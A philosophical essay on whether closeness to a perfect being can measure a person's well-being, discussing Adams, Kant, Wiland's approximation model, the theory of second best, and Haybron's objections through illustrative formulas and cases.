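The concept of perfection may also be coherent but have too little content to settle much. Leftow (2025), in *Perfection and Providence*, sums up the theologians' method in the rule "pick the best". For example, omnipotence is better than any lesser degree of power, so a perfect being has it unless it conflicts with something better. The rule gives no answer if there is no best option, if several options tie, or if nobody can tell which is best.

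Leftow applies this to providence, which concerns how much God controls what happens in the world. God might control everything directly, set the world up at the start and let it run, or leave some outcomes to the free choices of his creatures. Leftow argues that we can't infer from God's perfection which of these he does. One reason is that an omnipotent God could surely have made either a world in which everything is determined or one in which it isn't, and he would not have had both options if his perfect nature dictated one of them.

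He also considers how God might choose. Nobody can deduce the result from God's perfection if God picks arbitrarily or follows a personal preference, because no set of tastes is best, any more than it is best to prefer chocolate to vanilla. If God instead chooses whatever is best, the result might still be a world without free choices, since some particular world of that kind could be better even if worlds with free choices are the best kind in general. Human beings are probably in no position to judge whether there is such a world.

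Leftow's argument covers only providence, and he thinks the method does establish other attributes, such as omniscience. But human beings also face the question of how far to control other people. A father who wants to be more like a perfect being can't deduce from the concept whether to plan his daughter's career or let her find her own way. He can perhaps rule out neglecting her, if he is confident that a perfect being would be loving.

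Not everyone is confident even of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of God* describes two schools of Hindu thought which agree that ultimate reality is maximally great. According to Advaita Vedanta, it is a joyous consciousness with no attributes, which neither knows nor does anything. Theistic Vedantins think it is a supreme person, all-knowing, all-powerful and merciful. The two schools differ over metaphysics and scripture, but the encyclopedia suggests that their most fundamental difference is that the theists value love more.

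Christian theologians disagree in a similar way about compassion. Many have held that nothing outside God can affect him, and Anselm concluded that God shows mercy without feeling any compassion. Charles Hartshorne objected that we don't admire people who stay just as happy however much those around them suffer. Suppose a nurse lies awake worrying about her patients. On Anselm's view, she might come closer to perfection by caring for them just as well and feeling less, while on Hartshorne's, her distress may be part of what makes her like God.

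It isn't clear that a perfect being would be morally good in the sense of caring about people's welfare. *Perfect Goodness* points out that a perfect frog has webbed toes, but it doesn't follow that a perfect being has toes. Morality might likewise be a perfection only for creatures like us, especially if it rests on human sentiments or on our being vulnerable to one another. John Stuart Mill objected to this kind of view in 1865, asking why we should call God's goodness "goodness" if it is different in kind from ours. Someone who wants a standard can side with Mill and require that the ideal care about people's welfare, but they are then using human morality to decide what perfection includes.

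### A standard that exists only in thought

An ideal can be coherent and have enough content to be useful even if no such being exists. Kant thought that such an ideal could still guide people. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A569/B597), he distinguishes an idea from an ideal. Virtue and wisdom in their complete purity are ideas, and an idea supplies a rule. An ideal is an individual who fits the idea perfectly.

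Kant's example is the sage of the Stoics, ancient philosophers who held that a perfectly wise person would have everything needed for happiness. Kant says that the sage exists only in thought, but that people can still judge themselves by comparison with him and improve, even though they will never be his equal. He thinks reason needs the concept of something complete in order to estimate how far other things fall short, so he denies that the sage is a mere fantasy. But he advises against putting the sage in a novel, because a realistic character would have human limitations and readers might come to suspect that the goodness was fictional too.

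Kant says much the same about moral perfection. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he argues that we can owe our friends complete sincerity even if there has never been a completely sincere friend. He thinks we could recognise even Jesus as perfect only by comparing him with an ideal we already have. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he adds that we need no example from experience to take a morally perfect human being as our model.

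He seems to be right about sincerity. Someone who flatters a friend can see that telling her the truth would have been more sincere, without ever having met a perfectly sincere person. Similarly, physicists measure temperature from absolute zero, although they believe that nothing can be cooled that far. But Kant's reason for thinking that we need such ideals is less convincing, because people knew that ice was colder than soup long before anyone had thought of absolute zero.

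Kant also supports only part of an idealised-standard theory. His sage is a perfectly wise and virtuous human being, but not an omnipotent one, and Kant didn't equate becoming more like the sage with becoming better off. He thought virtue makes people worthy of happiness, which they may not get.

### What Adams loses if there is no God

God has a larger role in Adams's theory than the sage has in Kant's. For Adams, finite things are excellent because they resemble God, so it matters a good deal whether God exists. In the *Precis*, however, Adams claims only that likeness to God is the most plausible candidate for what excellence is "at least in a theistic context". He doesn't think that "good" means "like God", so if there were no God, people who call a concerto excellent would still mean the same thing, but either some other property would make it excellent or nothing would.

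Adams takes some of the other candidates seriously. One is a naturalistic theory developed by Richard Boyd. Adams (2003) says he argued against it at length because it was so close to his own theory, though he wasn't aiming for a definitive refutation. Another is a Platonic Form of the Good, though Adams (1979) complained that we don't understand what such a thing would be. In *Responses*, Adams sketches how a Platonist who didn't believe in God might explain moral obligation. On this account, people in a society with bad rules would be obliged to follow the best possible set instead. Adams doubts there is a single best set, because different sets probably have quite different advantages. So giving up God might bring back the problem of the missing maximum.

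An atheist could instead say that to be excellent is to resemble the God that Adams describes, whether or not he exists. People can resemble someone who doesn't exist, such as Sherlock Holmes. But the comparison with water, which Adams borrowed from Putnam, would no longer work. Chemists could find out what water is, and correct earlier beliefs about it, because there was water to examine. If God exists, he may be more compassionate than Anselm thought, and believers might somehow learn this. If he is only an idea, he is exactly as compassionate as the people who thought of him imagined. They may discover that their description has implications they hadn't noticed, but they can't examine God to find out whether it left something out.

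An agent with an imaginary ideal therefore depends more on whoever wrote the description. If the writer forgot to include compassion, the agent has to notice the omission from what it knows about good people, since there is no perfect being to correct it.

### Whether anyone could become perfect

Miksa (2026), in *Becoming Perfect and Other Axiological Advantages of Theism*, argues that people could reach the ideal if certain forms of theism are true, but not otherwise. His model is the Catholic belief that people in heaven see God's essence directly and share in his nature, while remaining distinct persons. Miksa thinks this would perfect them, and that it is arguably the greatest good anyone could have. They would also know they had been perfected, and have a loving relationship with perfection itself.

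Miksa argues that an imperfect being could become perfect only by sharing in a nature that is already perfect. On his view, a perfect being must always have been perfect and must not depend on anything else. Nobody can become such a being by trying, and it is doubtful that even an omnipotent benefactor could turn them into one. He compares an imperfect being to a man who has done something wrong. However small the wrong was, the man can't by his own efforts become someone who never did it. The difference between perfect and imperfect is therefore one of kind, not just degree.

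These claims are hard to combine. If having once been imperfect is a permanent flaw, people in heaven have that flaw too, however closely they are united with God. Miksa sometimes says only that they become *like* God. This is easier to accept, and becoming like God might be an enormous good without being perfection. Adams is more cautious, at least about life on earth. He thinks human goodness is always fragmentary and only God's is complete.

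Even if Miksa is right about the difference in kind, people can still get closer to the ideal. He allows that a man with one small sin may be closer to being sinless than worse sinners are. He also imagines a god who is all-powerful and perfectly good but doesn't know one minor mathematical truth that has nothing to do with human flourishing. Miksa thinks union with this god could not perfect anyone. But if well-being is a matter of degree, it is hard to believe that the god's ignorance of this truth would make much difference to how well people's lives went.

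## Measuring how close a life is to the ideal

A god who lacks only compassion seems far from perfection, while one who lacks only knowledge of a minor mathematical truth seems very close to it. So people evidently don't judge closeness to an ideal by counting what is missing. An agent that tries to bring someone closer to the ideal has to know how much each shortfall matters, and what to do when reducing one increases another. It could rely on the judgment of people who can recognize a good life, or use a formula.

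### The approximation model

In *Well-Being and Approximation* (2025), the philosopher Eric Wiland contrasts two accounts of how a person's well-being relates to the good things in her life. On the molecular model, her well-being is the sum of the things that are good for her, such as pleasures or friendships, minus the things that are bad for her, or some more complicated combination of the two. Wiland thinks almost every contemporary theory of well-being has this form. Hedonists count pleasures, preference theorists count satisfied desires, and objective-list theorists count the items on their lists.

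Wiland defends the approximation model, on which how well someone is doing depends on how closely her life resembles an ideal way to live. A thing is good for her because it brings her life closer to that ideal. He compares this to scoring in archery, where an arrow in the bull's eye scores ten, one in the innermost ring scores nine, and so on down to one at the edge. The score depends on where the arrow lands, and nobody works it out by listing the good features of the shot.

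Wiland presents the model as a form that theories with different ideals could share. His own example of an ideal is Aristotle's practically wise person, and he doesn't say that the ideal consists of power, knowledge and goodness. He also doesn't claim to have shown that the model is better than the molecular model. An idealised-standard theorist can take from him the claim that closeness to the ideal determines well-being, but has to find the ideal elsewhere.

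Wiland's main argument concerns people who fall short of the ideal. Aristotle thought well-being consists in virtuous activity and, on Wiland's reading, that virtue doesn't come in degrees. A man who is even slightly ungenerous can't act generously, just as nobody but Picasso can paint a Picasso. Since hardly anyone is fully virtuous, it seems to follow that hardly anyone is doing well, and that a decent man with a bad temper is no better off than a murderer. The Stoics accepted something like this. Wiland thinks Aristotle could avoid it by saying that it is good for people to come close to virtuous activity, even if they never achieve it.

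He illustrates this with seven characters who differ in their attitude to food and drink. The temperate person wants the right amount and has it, so she is doing best. The other six come in pairs, depending on whether their appetite is too strong or too weak.

| Distance from temperance | Appetite too strong | Appetite too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The continent person longs to overindulge but resists | The laboured eater has little appetite but eats properly anyway |
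| Medium | The incontinent person overindulges against his better judgment | The conflicted ascetic eats too little against his better judgment |
| Large | The intemperate person overindulges and sees nothing wrong with it | The insensitive person abstains and sees nothing wrong with it |

Wiland finds it difficult to see how the molecular model could explain this order as simply. But one could give each person one point each for wanting the right thing, judging rightly and acting rightly. The temperate person then gets three points, the pair nearest to her get two, the next pair get one, and the last pair get none. Wiland would answer that, for Aristotle, only the exercise of virtue is itself good for anyone. Eating a balanced diet is not, and the continent person has no virtue to exercise. An Aristotelian can fairly give this reply, but anyone who thinks that virtue comes in degrees can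 still use the points to explain the order.

The order is also easy to accept because it doesn't require weighing one trait against another. The continent person gets right everything the incontinent person gets right, and also resists the cake. It would be much harder to say whether a brave glutton is closer to the ideal than a temperate coward.

The model also allows for several ideals. Different people might have different ideals, a person's ideal might change as she gets older, and one person might have several at once. If a life of contemplation and a life of politics are equally good for someone, Wiland suggests, her well-being may depend on how close she is to the nearer one. This can account for the well-being of Heathwood's carpenter if a life of skilled craftsmanship is among the ideals. But adding an ideal can raise a person's measured well-being and never lower it, because only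 the distance to the nearest ideal counts. With a long enough list, everyone would count as very well off, including the mathematician who counts blades of grass. Wiland leaves the choice of which lives belong on the list to particular theories.

Having two ideals also makes it risky to go halfway. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra adapt Amartya Sen's wine example. A host's guests all prefer red wine to white, but he doesn't have enough red for everyone, so he serves a mixture because it is closer to red than white wine would be. The guests would probably like the mixture less than white wine. Similarly, an agent that persuades a contented philosopher to spend half her time running for office might leave her worse off than if she had kept to philosophy.

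### Judging closeness without a formula

Wiland says that closeness is not exact and that people judge it somewhat as they judge works of art. He calls it a fantasy that philosophy could let anyone settle every comparison between imperfect lives. He may well be right. Doctors can often tell which of two patients is healthier without a formula, and an agent could learn from many such judgments.

However, an agent often needs more than a ranking of lives. Suppose an operation will probably restore a musician's hearing but might leave her paralysed. The agent may know that her life would be closest to the ideal if she could hear, less close if she stayed deaf, and least close if she were paralysed. To decide whether the likely gain justifies the risk, the agent must also compare the sizes of the gaps between these outcomes.

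The archery analogy also has no counterpart for lives that are worse than no life at all. On the molecular model, these are lives in which the bads outweigh the goods, but on the approximation model, someone has to decide how far from the ideal a life must be to count as worse than none.

Another difficulty is deciding which resemblances to look for. Wiland borrows an example from Gabriel Richardson Lear about Jean Brodie, the charismatic schoolteacher in Muriel Spark's novel, whose pupils think rounded vowels are marvellous because Miss Brodie has them. Wiland uses it to show that an ideal can make its features valuable, instead of being ideal because of them. But Miss Brodie also admires Mussolini, and an agent that took her as its ideal would need some reason not to imitate that.

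Counting every shared feature can't measure how close a life is to the ideal. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) discusses Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", according to which any two things have the same number of predicates in common. For example, suppose every possible group drawn from a saint, a nurse and a burglar counts as a property that its members share. The saint and the nurse then share two properties, being either the saint or the nurse and being any of the three. The saint and the burglar also share two, so by this count the burglar is as similar to the saint as the nurse is. Excluding properties like "being either the saint or the burglar" would avoid this result, but it requires deciding which properties matter. According to *Overall similarity, natural properties, and paraphrases* (2014), David Lewis held that there is no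 definite fact about which things are more alike overall until the context settles this.

Even people who agree on the relevant features may be unable to combine them into a single measure of closeness. Michael Morreau's *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) considers several ways to do this and rejects them all. One life can safely be ranked closer to the ideal than another if it is closer in some respect and no further away in any other, but this rule leaves most pairs of lives unranked.

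One could instead count a life as closer to the ideal than another if it does better in most respects, but the resulting rankings may be incoherent. Suppose Ruth has the most power, followed by Simon and then Tara. Simon has the most knowledge, followed by Tara and then Ruth. Tara has the most goodness, followed by Ruth and then Simon. Tara beats Ruth in two of the three respects, Simon beats Tara in two, and Ruth beats Simon in two. An agent using this rule would replace a life like Ruth's with one like Tara's, then with one like Simon's, and then with one like Ruth's again, and would count every step as an improvement.

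Ranking the respects in order of importance avoids the circle. But if goodness comes first, an agent would take away everything a woman knows to make her very slightly kinder. Morreau calls such a ranking dictatorial. He adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that one respect must always override the others in this way if overall similarity depends only on similarity in each respect.

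A rule for how much goodness makes up for a given loss of knowledge would help, but Morreau thinks that there generally isn't one. He is criticising the use of overall similarity in metaphysics, and a theorist who measures well-being by closeness to an ideal is in a slightly better position, because they can appeal to what matters in a person's life. But then the facts about what matters determine the ranking, and resemblance to the ideal adds little.

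### Scoring lives from 0 to 1

Suppose that someone scores each life anyway, from 0 to 1 on power, knowledge and goodness, in that order, so the ideal is (1, 1, 1). The scores and formulas from here on are only illustrations. Life A, at (0.9, 0.9, 0.2), belongs to a brilliant and influential surgeon who is callous to nearly everyone. Life B, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), belongs to a reasonably capable, well-informed and kind school secretary.

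The simplest measure adds up the shortfalls. The surgeon falls short by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes 1.0. The secretary falls short by 0.4 in each of power, knowledge and goodness, which makes 1.2, so the surgeon is closer to the ideal. Another measure is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. The surgeon's distance is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64), or about 0.81, and the secretary's is √(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16), or about 0.69, so the secretary is closer by this measure.

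The results differ because squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. Choosing between the measures therefore means deciding how bad it is for a life to be lopsided. Adams declined to answer a similar question about Gandhi and Nehru.

Multiplying the scores penalises lopsidedness even more heavily. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, does this for whole societies, in a simple model where freedom, equality and security are each necessary for a society to have any value. Applied to lives, his formula gives the surgeon 0.162 and the secretary 0.216. It would also give a score of zero to a kind and learned woman with no power, which is hard to believe.

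If the approximation model measures distance from the ideal by adding the shortfalls, it ranks lives in the same order as a molecular model that treats power, knowledge and goodness as three separate goods of equal weight. The total shortfall is always 3 minus the sum of the scores, so the life with the smallest total shortfall also has the highest sum. Theorists who hold the two models would disagree about why the surgeon is better off than the secretary, but agents following either model would act the same way.

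Adding the shortfalls without weights treats power, knowledge and goodness as equally important, which is itself a choice. If goodness counts for more than one and a half times as much as each of the other two, the secretary comes out ahead.

The result also depends on how the scores are spaced, which is a less obvious choice. Suppose another assessor replaces every goodness score with its square root. Perfect goodness is still 1, its complete absence is still 0, and everyone stays in the same order. But the surgeon's goodness rises from 0.2 to about 0.45 and the secretary's from 0.6 to about 0.77. Their straight-line distances from the ideal are now 0.57 and 0.61, so the surgeon is closer again. To decide which assessor is right, we would have to know whether the step from cruel to indifferent is as big as the step from indifferent to kind. Most people can roughly rank their acquaintances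 by kindness, but they would have trouble answering that question.

These measures describe a life at one time, and Wiland also writes about closeness at a time. A doctor deciding whether to recommend a treatment that improves a patient's life but shortens it also has to combine closeness across times. If closeness runs from 0 to 1, forty years at 0.8 have a higher average than eighty years at 0.5 but a lower total, 32 against 40.

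### Ideals without an upper limit

Giving perfection a score of 1 assumes that it is a finite distance away, but a perfect being's power or knowledge might have no limit. If the ideal amount of knowledge is infinite, a professor and a newborn baby both fall infinitely short of it, because subtracting a finite amount from infinity still leaves infinity. Everyone is then equally far from the ideal, which is even less helpful than the Stoics' view.

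The standard trick is to compress the scale so that even an infinite amount gets a finite score. One way is to replace each raw score x with x/(c + x), where c is positive. The result starts at 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. When x equals c, the result is one half, so choosing c means deciding how much power or knowledge puts someone halfway to perfection.

The choice of c can reverse the ranking of two lives. Suppose two lives have raw scores on two scales, C = (1, 20) and D = (4, 4). If c is 1, C gets 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45 and D gets 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, so D is closer to the ideal. If c is 10, C gets 0.09 + 0.67 = 0.76 and D gets 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.57, so C is closer. The order changes when c is about 3.4. A small c helps the balanced life because further increases in a high score soon add little, while a large c lets a person go on gaining from more of what she already has. An infinite ideal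 is infinitely far away whatever the value of c, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

A finite maximum can also cause problems. If a score of 1 for knowledge means knowing every truth, every human presumably scores very close to 0, and a physicist scores barely higher than a six-year-old. Differences in goodness might be much larger. An agent that added up the scores would then hardly ever educate anyone.

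Wiland's version avoids these problems because its ideal is human. He compares well-being to health, which seems to have a perfect degree but not an infinite one. Human beings can attend to only so much at once. Aristotle observed that people who love the flute can't follow an argument if they overhear someone playing, so adding music to a philosopher's life may spoil the philosophy. If Wiland is right, there is a point beyond which a human life can't get better. But someone who chose a perfect being as the ideal in order to go beyond human limits can't use those limits to set the scale.

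### The second-best problem

Every measure so far assumes that more power, knowledge or goodness is an improvement if nothing else changes. Economists have a well-known reason to be suspicious of assumptions like this. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, Lipsey and Lancaster (1973, first published in 1956) set out a theorem that they thought other economists kept rediscovering in particular cases without recognising it.

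Economists had shown that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that this doesn't mean governments should make each market as competitive as possible when they can't fix all of them. Wiland gives the example of a tax on cars that a government can't repeal. The tax may lead people to buy trucks they wouldn't otherwise want. Adding a tax on trucks may then make the economy more efficient, even though it takes the economy further from the ideal of having neither tax.

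The theorem itself is about maximisation in general. In Wiens's exposition, there is a quantity F to maximise, which depends on several variables, and a constraint G that forces trade-offs between them. At the best point, the variables satisfy

F₁/Fₙ = G₁/Gₙ, F₂/Fₙ = G₂/Gₙ, and so on,

where F₁ is the effect on F of a small increase in the first variable, G₁ is its effect on the constraint, and the nth variable serves as a standard of comparison. In words, the rate at which one variable makes up for another in value equals the rate at which one can actually trade them. Lipsey and Lancaster then suppose that something prevents the first equation from holding. They prove that the remaining conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

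Philosophers often overstate this result. Hammerton and Patra criticise several for claiming that the second-best option must differ from the best in every respect, when the theorem shows only that it may. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns the ratios between variables, and that it applies only when the variables trade off against each other and their contributions to value are not separable. Contributions are not separable when the value of a little more of one variable depends on how much there is of another.

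Getting closer to the ideal can make someone worse off, as Hammerton and Patra's example of two pills shows. One pill treats a heart condition, and the other prevents the first pill's debilitating side effects. It is best to take both, but a patient who can get only the heart pill may be better off with neither. Closeness can also mislead when value jumps suddenly. In another of their examples, a government adds $1,000 to a pension if the saver contributes at least $1,000. A saver who puts in $900 has come close to the best contribution but gets none of the government's money. Similarly, a passenger who has learned nine tenths of how to land a plane should probably not try to land one.

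Wiland applies the problem to a woman called Luisa, who has most of the virtues but can't become temperate. When she sees her friends, she eats and drinks too much. An ideal person would see her friends often, but Luisa may be better off spending more evenings at home. The approximation model therefore seems to be a bad guide for her, since seeing her friends less would make her less like the ideal in one more respect.

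Wiland replies that overall closeness is what counts, and that the model doesn't imply that people should copy the ideal one trait at a time. Drinking too much may be a large departure from the ideal, while staying in and drinking moderately with some effort may be two small ones. If so, the quiet life is closer overall, and the model yields the right advice. He admits that the comparison could go either way, and that the problem might be serious for a theory that scores lives on separate dimensions and adds up the results.

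This reply saves the model but makes it less useful. If overall closeness means similarity in features, Luisa's better life may not be the more similar one. If it means whatever makes one life better than another, the better life is closer by definition, but nobody can use closeness to find out which life is better. Most readers probably decide first that Luisa should stay at home, because they know what drinking does to people, and only then conclude that staying at home is closer to the ideal.

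The same difficulty arises for power, knowledge and goodness. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a person's well-being is

W = p + k + g − 2p(1 − g),

where p, k and g are her scores for power, knowledge and goodness. The last term is a penalty for having power without the goodness to use it well. W is highest at the ideal, where it is 3. Collecting the terms that contain p gives W = k + g + p(2g − 1), so extra power raises W if g is above 0.5 and lowers it if g is below 0.5.

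The secretary, whose goodness is 0.6, would benefit slightly from more power. For the surgeon, whose goodness is 0.2, every extra 0.1 of power lowers W by 0.06. If nothing can make him kinder, the best thing for him is to lose all his power, which would raise his W from 0.56 to 1.10. But losing it would also take him further from the ideal, increasing his total shortfall from 1.0 to 1.9. An agent that promoted closeness to the ideal would instead give him more power, for example by making him head of the hospital.

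The formula assumes that the surgeon's power isn't perfectly good for him. That could be wrong, since his power might be bad only for his patients. But whenever the benefit of one quality depends on having enough of another, whatever the exact formula, a theorist can agree completely about the ideal and still get the wrong answer for someone far from it.

Schwarz suggests a way out. If the features used to describe a life are basic goods, each of which contributes separately and is always better to have more of, then the closest achievable life is plausibly also the best one. The surgeon's case violates this condition, since power isn't always better to have more of. One can repair it by changing the list. The formula for W is equivalent to

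W = k + g + pg − p(1 − g),

in which pg can stand for power used well and p(1 − g) for power used badly. The ideal life has a score of 1 for knowledge, goodness and power used well, and 0 for power used badly. If one adds up the shortfalls on these four scales, counting any power used badly as a shortfall, the total is exactly 3 − W. The closest life is now always the best one.

Nobody could have drawn up the new list without already knowing that badly used power makes a life worse, and by how much. The repaired measure is also just the molecular model, since it adds up three goods and subtracts a bad. Hammerton and Patra similarly argue that, in general, resemblance to the best option is a fallible rule of thumb that is useful to people who don't know how value depends on the features of their options, but unnecessary for people who do.

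Societies that differ in whether they hold elections, allow protest and have a free press illustrate the rule. If two societies are alike except that one has a freer press, the rule ranks that one as more democratic. If one society has elections but no right to protest, and another has the right to protest but no elections, the rule can't rank them until someone weighs elections against the right to protest.

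An agent often won't know how one person's qualities interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered policymakers in a similar position, who can't tell which way to depart from the ideal rule for a market, and argued that they should follow the ideal rule. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that Ng's assumptions support leaving things as they are. Suppose the best setting of a policy is equally likely to be one unit above or below the present one, and the damage is the square of the distance from the best setting. Moving half a unit in the right direction reduces the damage from 1 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75. Moving half a unit in the wrong direction increases it from 1 to 2.25, a loss of 1.25, so the move does harm on average.

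Lipsey also rejects the assumption that damage always grows at an increasing rate as distance from the ideal increases. Raising a tax on peanuts does no further harm once people have stopped buying peanuts, so the damage must level off. Where it is levelling off, a small change may be a good bet. He concludes that there is no general presumption in favour of any piecemeal change or the status quo, and that policymakers have to study the particular case. If the same is true of people, the fact that a perfect being would be powerful is no reason to seek a promotion for a man when one has no idea how it would affect him.

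Ideals can still be useful despite these problems. Wiens's earlier paper *Assessing ideal theories* argues that the theory of second best doesn't refute the view that political reformers should aim at an ideally just society. But the theory does mean that reformers must investigate causes and compare alternatives, which people who describe ideal societies usually leave to others.

### What the ideal leaves undecided

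Adding shortfalls, measuring straight-line distance, multiplying scores and calculating W all rank the life at (1, 1, 1) first, but they don't all rank the surgeon and the secretary in the same order. So someone could have a complete description of a perfect life and still not know which of the two is doing better, because that depends on how imperfect lives compare.

The ideal helps somewhat in choosing the features, since it picks out power, knowledge and goodness rather than vowel sounds. It might also help show how these features fit together. A perfect being never uses power badly, so one could infer that power is worth having only when goodness governs it. But this doesn't determine how good the surgeon must be before he benefits from more power. The threshold of 0.5 came from the 2 in the formula, and replacing it with a 4 would raise the threshold to 0.75.

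Mawson holds that an ability is a power only if it is good to have. This view would avoid the problem, since the surgeon's influence over the hospital might then not count as power. But the assessor would have to decide whether the influence counts before giving him a score.

An all-knowing perfect being could presumably tell us which of the two is better off, but we would then be using the ideal as an advisor, and the surgeon's resemblance to it would no longer matter.

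Someone who wants a complete ranking therefore has to decide how to space the scores, how much of one quality makes up for another, how bad it is to be lopsided, how the qualities interact, how to combine different times, and when a life becomes worse than nothing. Ordinary moral and practical judgment can narrow the options, though probably not to a single formula. An agent could still act where all the reasonable formulas agree. Teaching the secretary first aid and making the surgeon kinder are improvements by every measure described here. Putting the surgeon in charge of the hospital is an improvement by most of them but lowers W, so a cautious agent would leave him where he is.

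## Showing that closeness to the ideal is good for this person

If coming closer to perfection isn't a benefit, a change might be bad for someone even if it brings them closer to the ideal on every reasonable formula. Heathwood's carpenter raises this doubt, but he is an awkward test case because he would hate studying chemistry and might not learn much. A better test case is someone who could gain in power, knowledge and goodness all at once, and would quite enjoy it.

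### Excellence without benefit

Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, describes such a person. Angela is a senior British diplomat who, at 62, can afford to retire. She and her husband plan to move to a villa in Tuscany, where they have good friends and would be much closer to their daughter and grandchildren in Milan. A political crisis breaks out overseas, and the government asks her to take a post in which she might help prevent a war. Others could do the job, though none as well. The work would be tiring but not unpleasant on the whole, and she would still see something of her family. Nobody would blame her for refusing. She accepts, does much to keep the peace for six years, and then has five agreeable years of retirement before she dies of a stroke. She would have had the same stroke at the same time if she had retired at 62.

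Haybron thinks the posting makes Angela's life more excellent but worse for her. She is more admirable as a diplomat than she would be if she retired to walk in the Tuscan countryside, and she uses more of her abilities. But she gives up six years of a life she would find much more satisfying. The posting also gives her more influence, teaches her more about the world and lets her do more good, so it brings her closer to the ideal however one weighs power, knowledge and goodness. But most people would probably still say she would be better off retiring.

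Some philosophers deny that Angela loses anything. D. Z. Phillips and John McDowell have argued that nothing virtue requires seems a real loss to a truly virtuous person. Haybron asks how she should react if her superiors, who know what she gave up, took her decision for granted and demanded more. He thinks she would be right to feel insulted, and that we would think less of her if she didn't. That seems right, but it shows only that she gave something up. A man who spends his Saturday cooking for friends can reasonably resent it if they don't thank him, even if he had a better day than he would have had alone.

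Antti Kauppinen defends perfectionism against Haybron in *Working Hard and Kicking Back* (2009) by looking at how a life develops over time. A perfectionist who judges whole lives can say that Angela has already had a distinguished career, so six more years of diplomacy would add little, while her life has had less room for friendship and leisure. This is a sensible reply about Angela, but it is harder to give if the ideal is a perfect being, because an ideal without human limits never gives anyone a reason to think they have done enough.

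Haybron's other main example is harder for perfectionists to explain. Frank is a successful artist who sails, plays chess and plays bass in a jazz combo. When two friends die, he takes in their son Dennis, who is severely autistic and has cerebral palsy, to keep him out of an institution. Frank now has little time for anything else, and he earns his living from duller commercial art. He is more admirable than before, but he exercises fewer of his capacities. Haybron thinks perfectionists confuse being admirable with developing one's capacities. If excellence means developing one's capacities, they can agree that Frank would have been better off without Dennis, but they lose the traditional connection between well-being and virtue. If it means being admirable, they have to say that Frank benefited from his sacrifice.

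On an idealised standard, Frank has gained goodness but has perhaps lost some knowledge and power, so whether he is better off depends on how the three are weighted. Giving goodness a large weight stops the standard from favouring clever tyrants, but it might also lead an agent trying to benefit Frank to look for a second child for him to adopt.

Haybron explains these cases by calling well-being a "success value", which concerns whether a creature achieves its goals. His "goals" include what someone would want if fully informed, how a creature tends to grow, and what it responds to with pleasure. Excellence is a "performance value", which concerns doing things well or being a good example of one's kind. We sympathise with people whose lives are going badly for them, and admire people who are excellent. A mother deciding which of her children needs more help usually asks which one is struggling.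 She might give the least skilled child more attention, but Haybron thinks this would normally be for the sake of that child's later success or enjoyment.

A perfectionist can reply that if human beings naturally tend towards knowledge, then knowledge may be one of their goals, in Haybron's broad sense, whether or not they consciously want it. The perfectionist can also ask why anyone should have to explain what makes excellence beneficial. As *Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism* points out, every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and Guy Fletcher has observed that a hedonist has no obvious informative answer to why pleasure is good for people. That is a fair point, but few people doubt that pleasure benefits the person who feels it, while Angela's case is a reason to doubt that excellence benefits the person who has it.

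Haybron also suggests why the perfectionist view is appealing. Aristotelians begin by asking what to aim at in life, and a good answer includes everything worth having, of which well-being is only a part. Most parents want their children to be good people whether or not being good benefits the children. An idealised-standard theorist could retreat to saying that the ideal describes a good life, not a life that is good for the person living it. This would leave the ideal unchanged, but an agent instructed to benefit Angela would need a different theory.

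Adams's answer keeps the connection with well-being, because he thinks people benefit from excellent things only by enjoying them. Good company, good books and the Tuscan countryside are excellent too, and Angela would enjoy them more than negotiations. Adams offers no formula, but suppose, as an illustration, that we multiply the excellence of what she does in a year by how much she enjoys it. The posting might get 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and retirement 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. On Adams's view, the ideal still determines which enjoyments count, but an agent can help Angela by finding excellent things for her to enjoy, even if she never comes closer to the ideal herself.

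### Goods that leave a person cold

Requiring enjoyment also partly answers the alienation objection. In Peter Railton's standard formulation, from *Facts and Values* (1986), nothing can be intrinsically valuable for a person unless it has some connection with things that would appeal to him, at least a little, if he were rational and well informed. Railton thought that a conception of someone's good that might fail to engage him in any such way would be "intolerably alienated". If the carpenter understood what organic chemistry had to offer and still felt nothing, then on this view it isn't good for him to know it.

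Philosophers often quote this remark but disagree about what it requires. On one reading, nothing is good for someone unless they value it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, thinks this is too strict. He imagines someone who is always enjoying herself, eating, dancing and reading, but who doesn't value enjoyment. Her life still seems better for her than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo proposes instead that a thing is good for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling. His example is Ann, whose work is tedious, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. On this view, none of these is good for her, because nothing about them appeals to her. But a man who doesn't value friendship may still have benefited from his friends if he has had a lot of fun with them.

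Fanciullo's condition would remove much of the original ideal. Someone can know the periodic table, or control a large budget, and feel nothing about it. Knowledge and power as such would then not be good for anyone, though knowledge that someone finds interesting could be. An idealised-standard theorist might welcome this. The condition only rules things out, so it can't show that Rawls's mathematician should spend her life counting blades of grass, however much she likes it. A theorist who accepts both the condition and the ideal can say that chemistry is wrong for the carpenter because it bores him, and that counting grass is wrong for the mathematician because it is trivial.

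Other philosophers reject the objection outright. Richard Arneson disputes Railton's claim in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). Someone who shares this view might cite a depressed woman who no longer feels anything for her children. It would be odd to say that her relationship with them has stopped being good for her. But Railton could perhaps reply that depression prevents her from responding as she otherwise would, whereas the carpenter may not be impaired in any such way.

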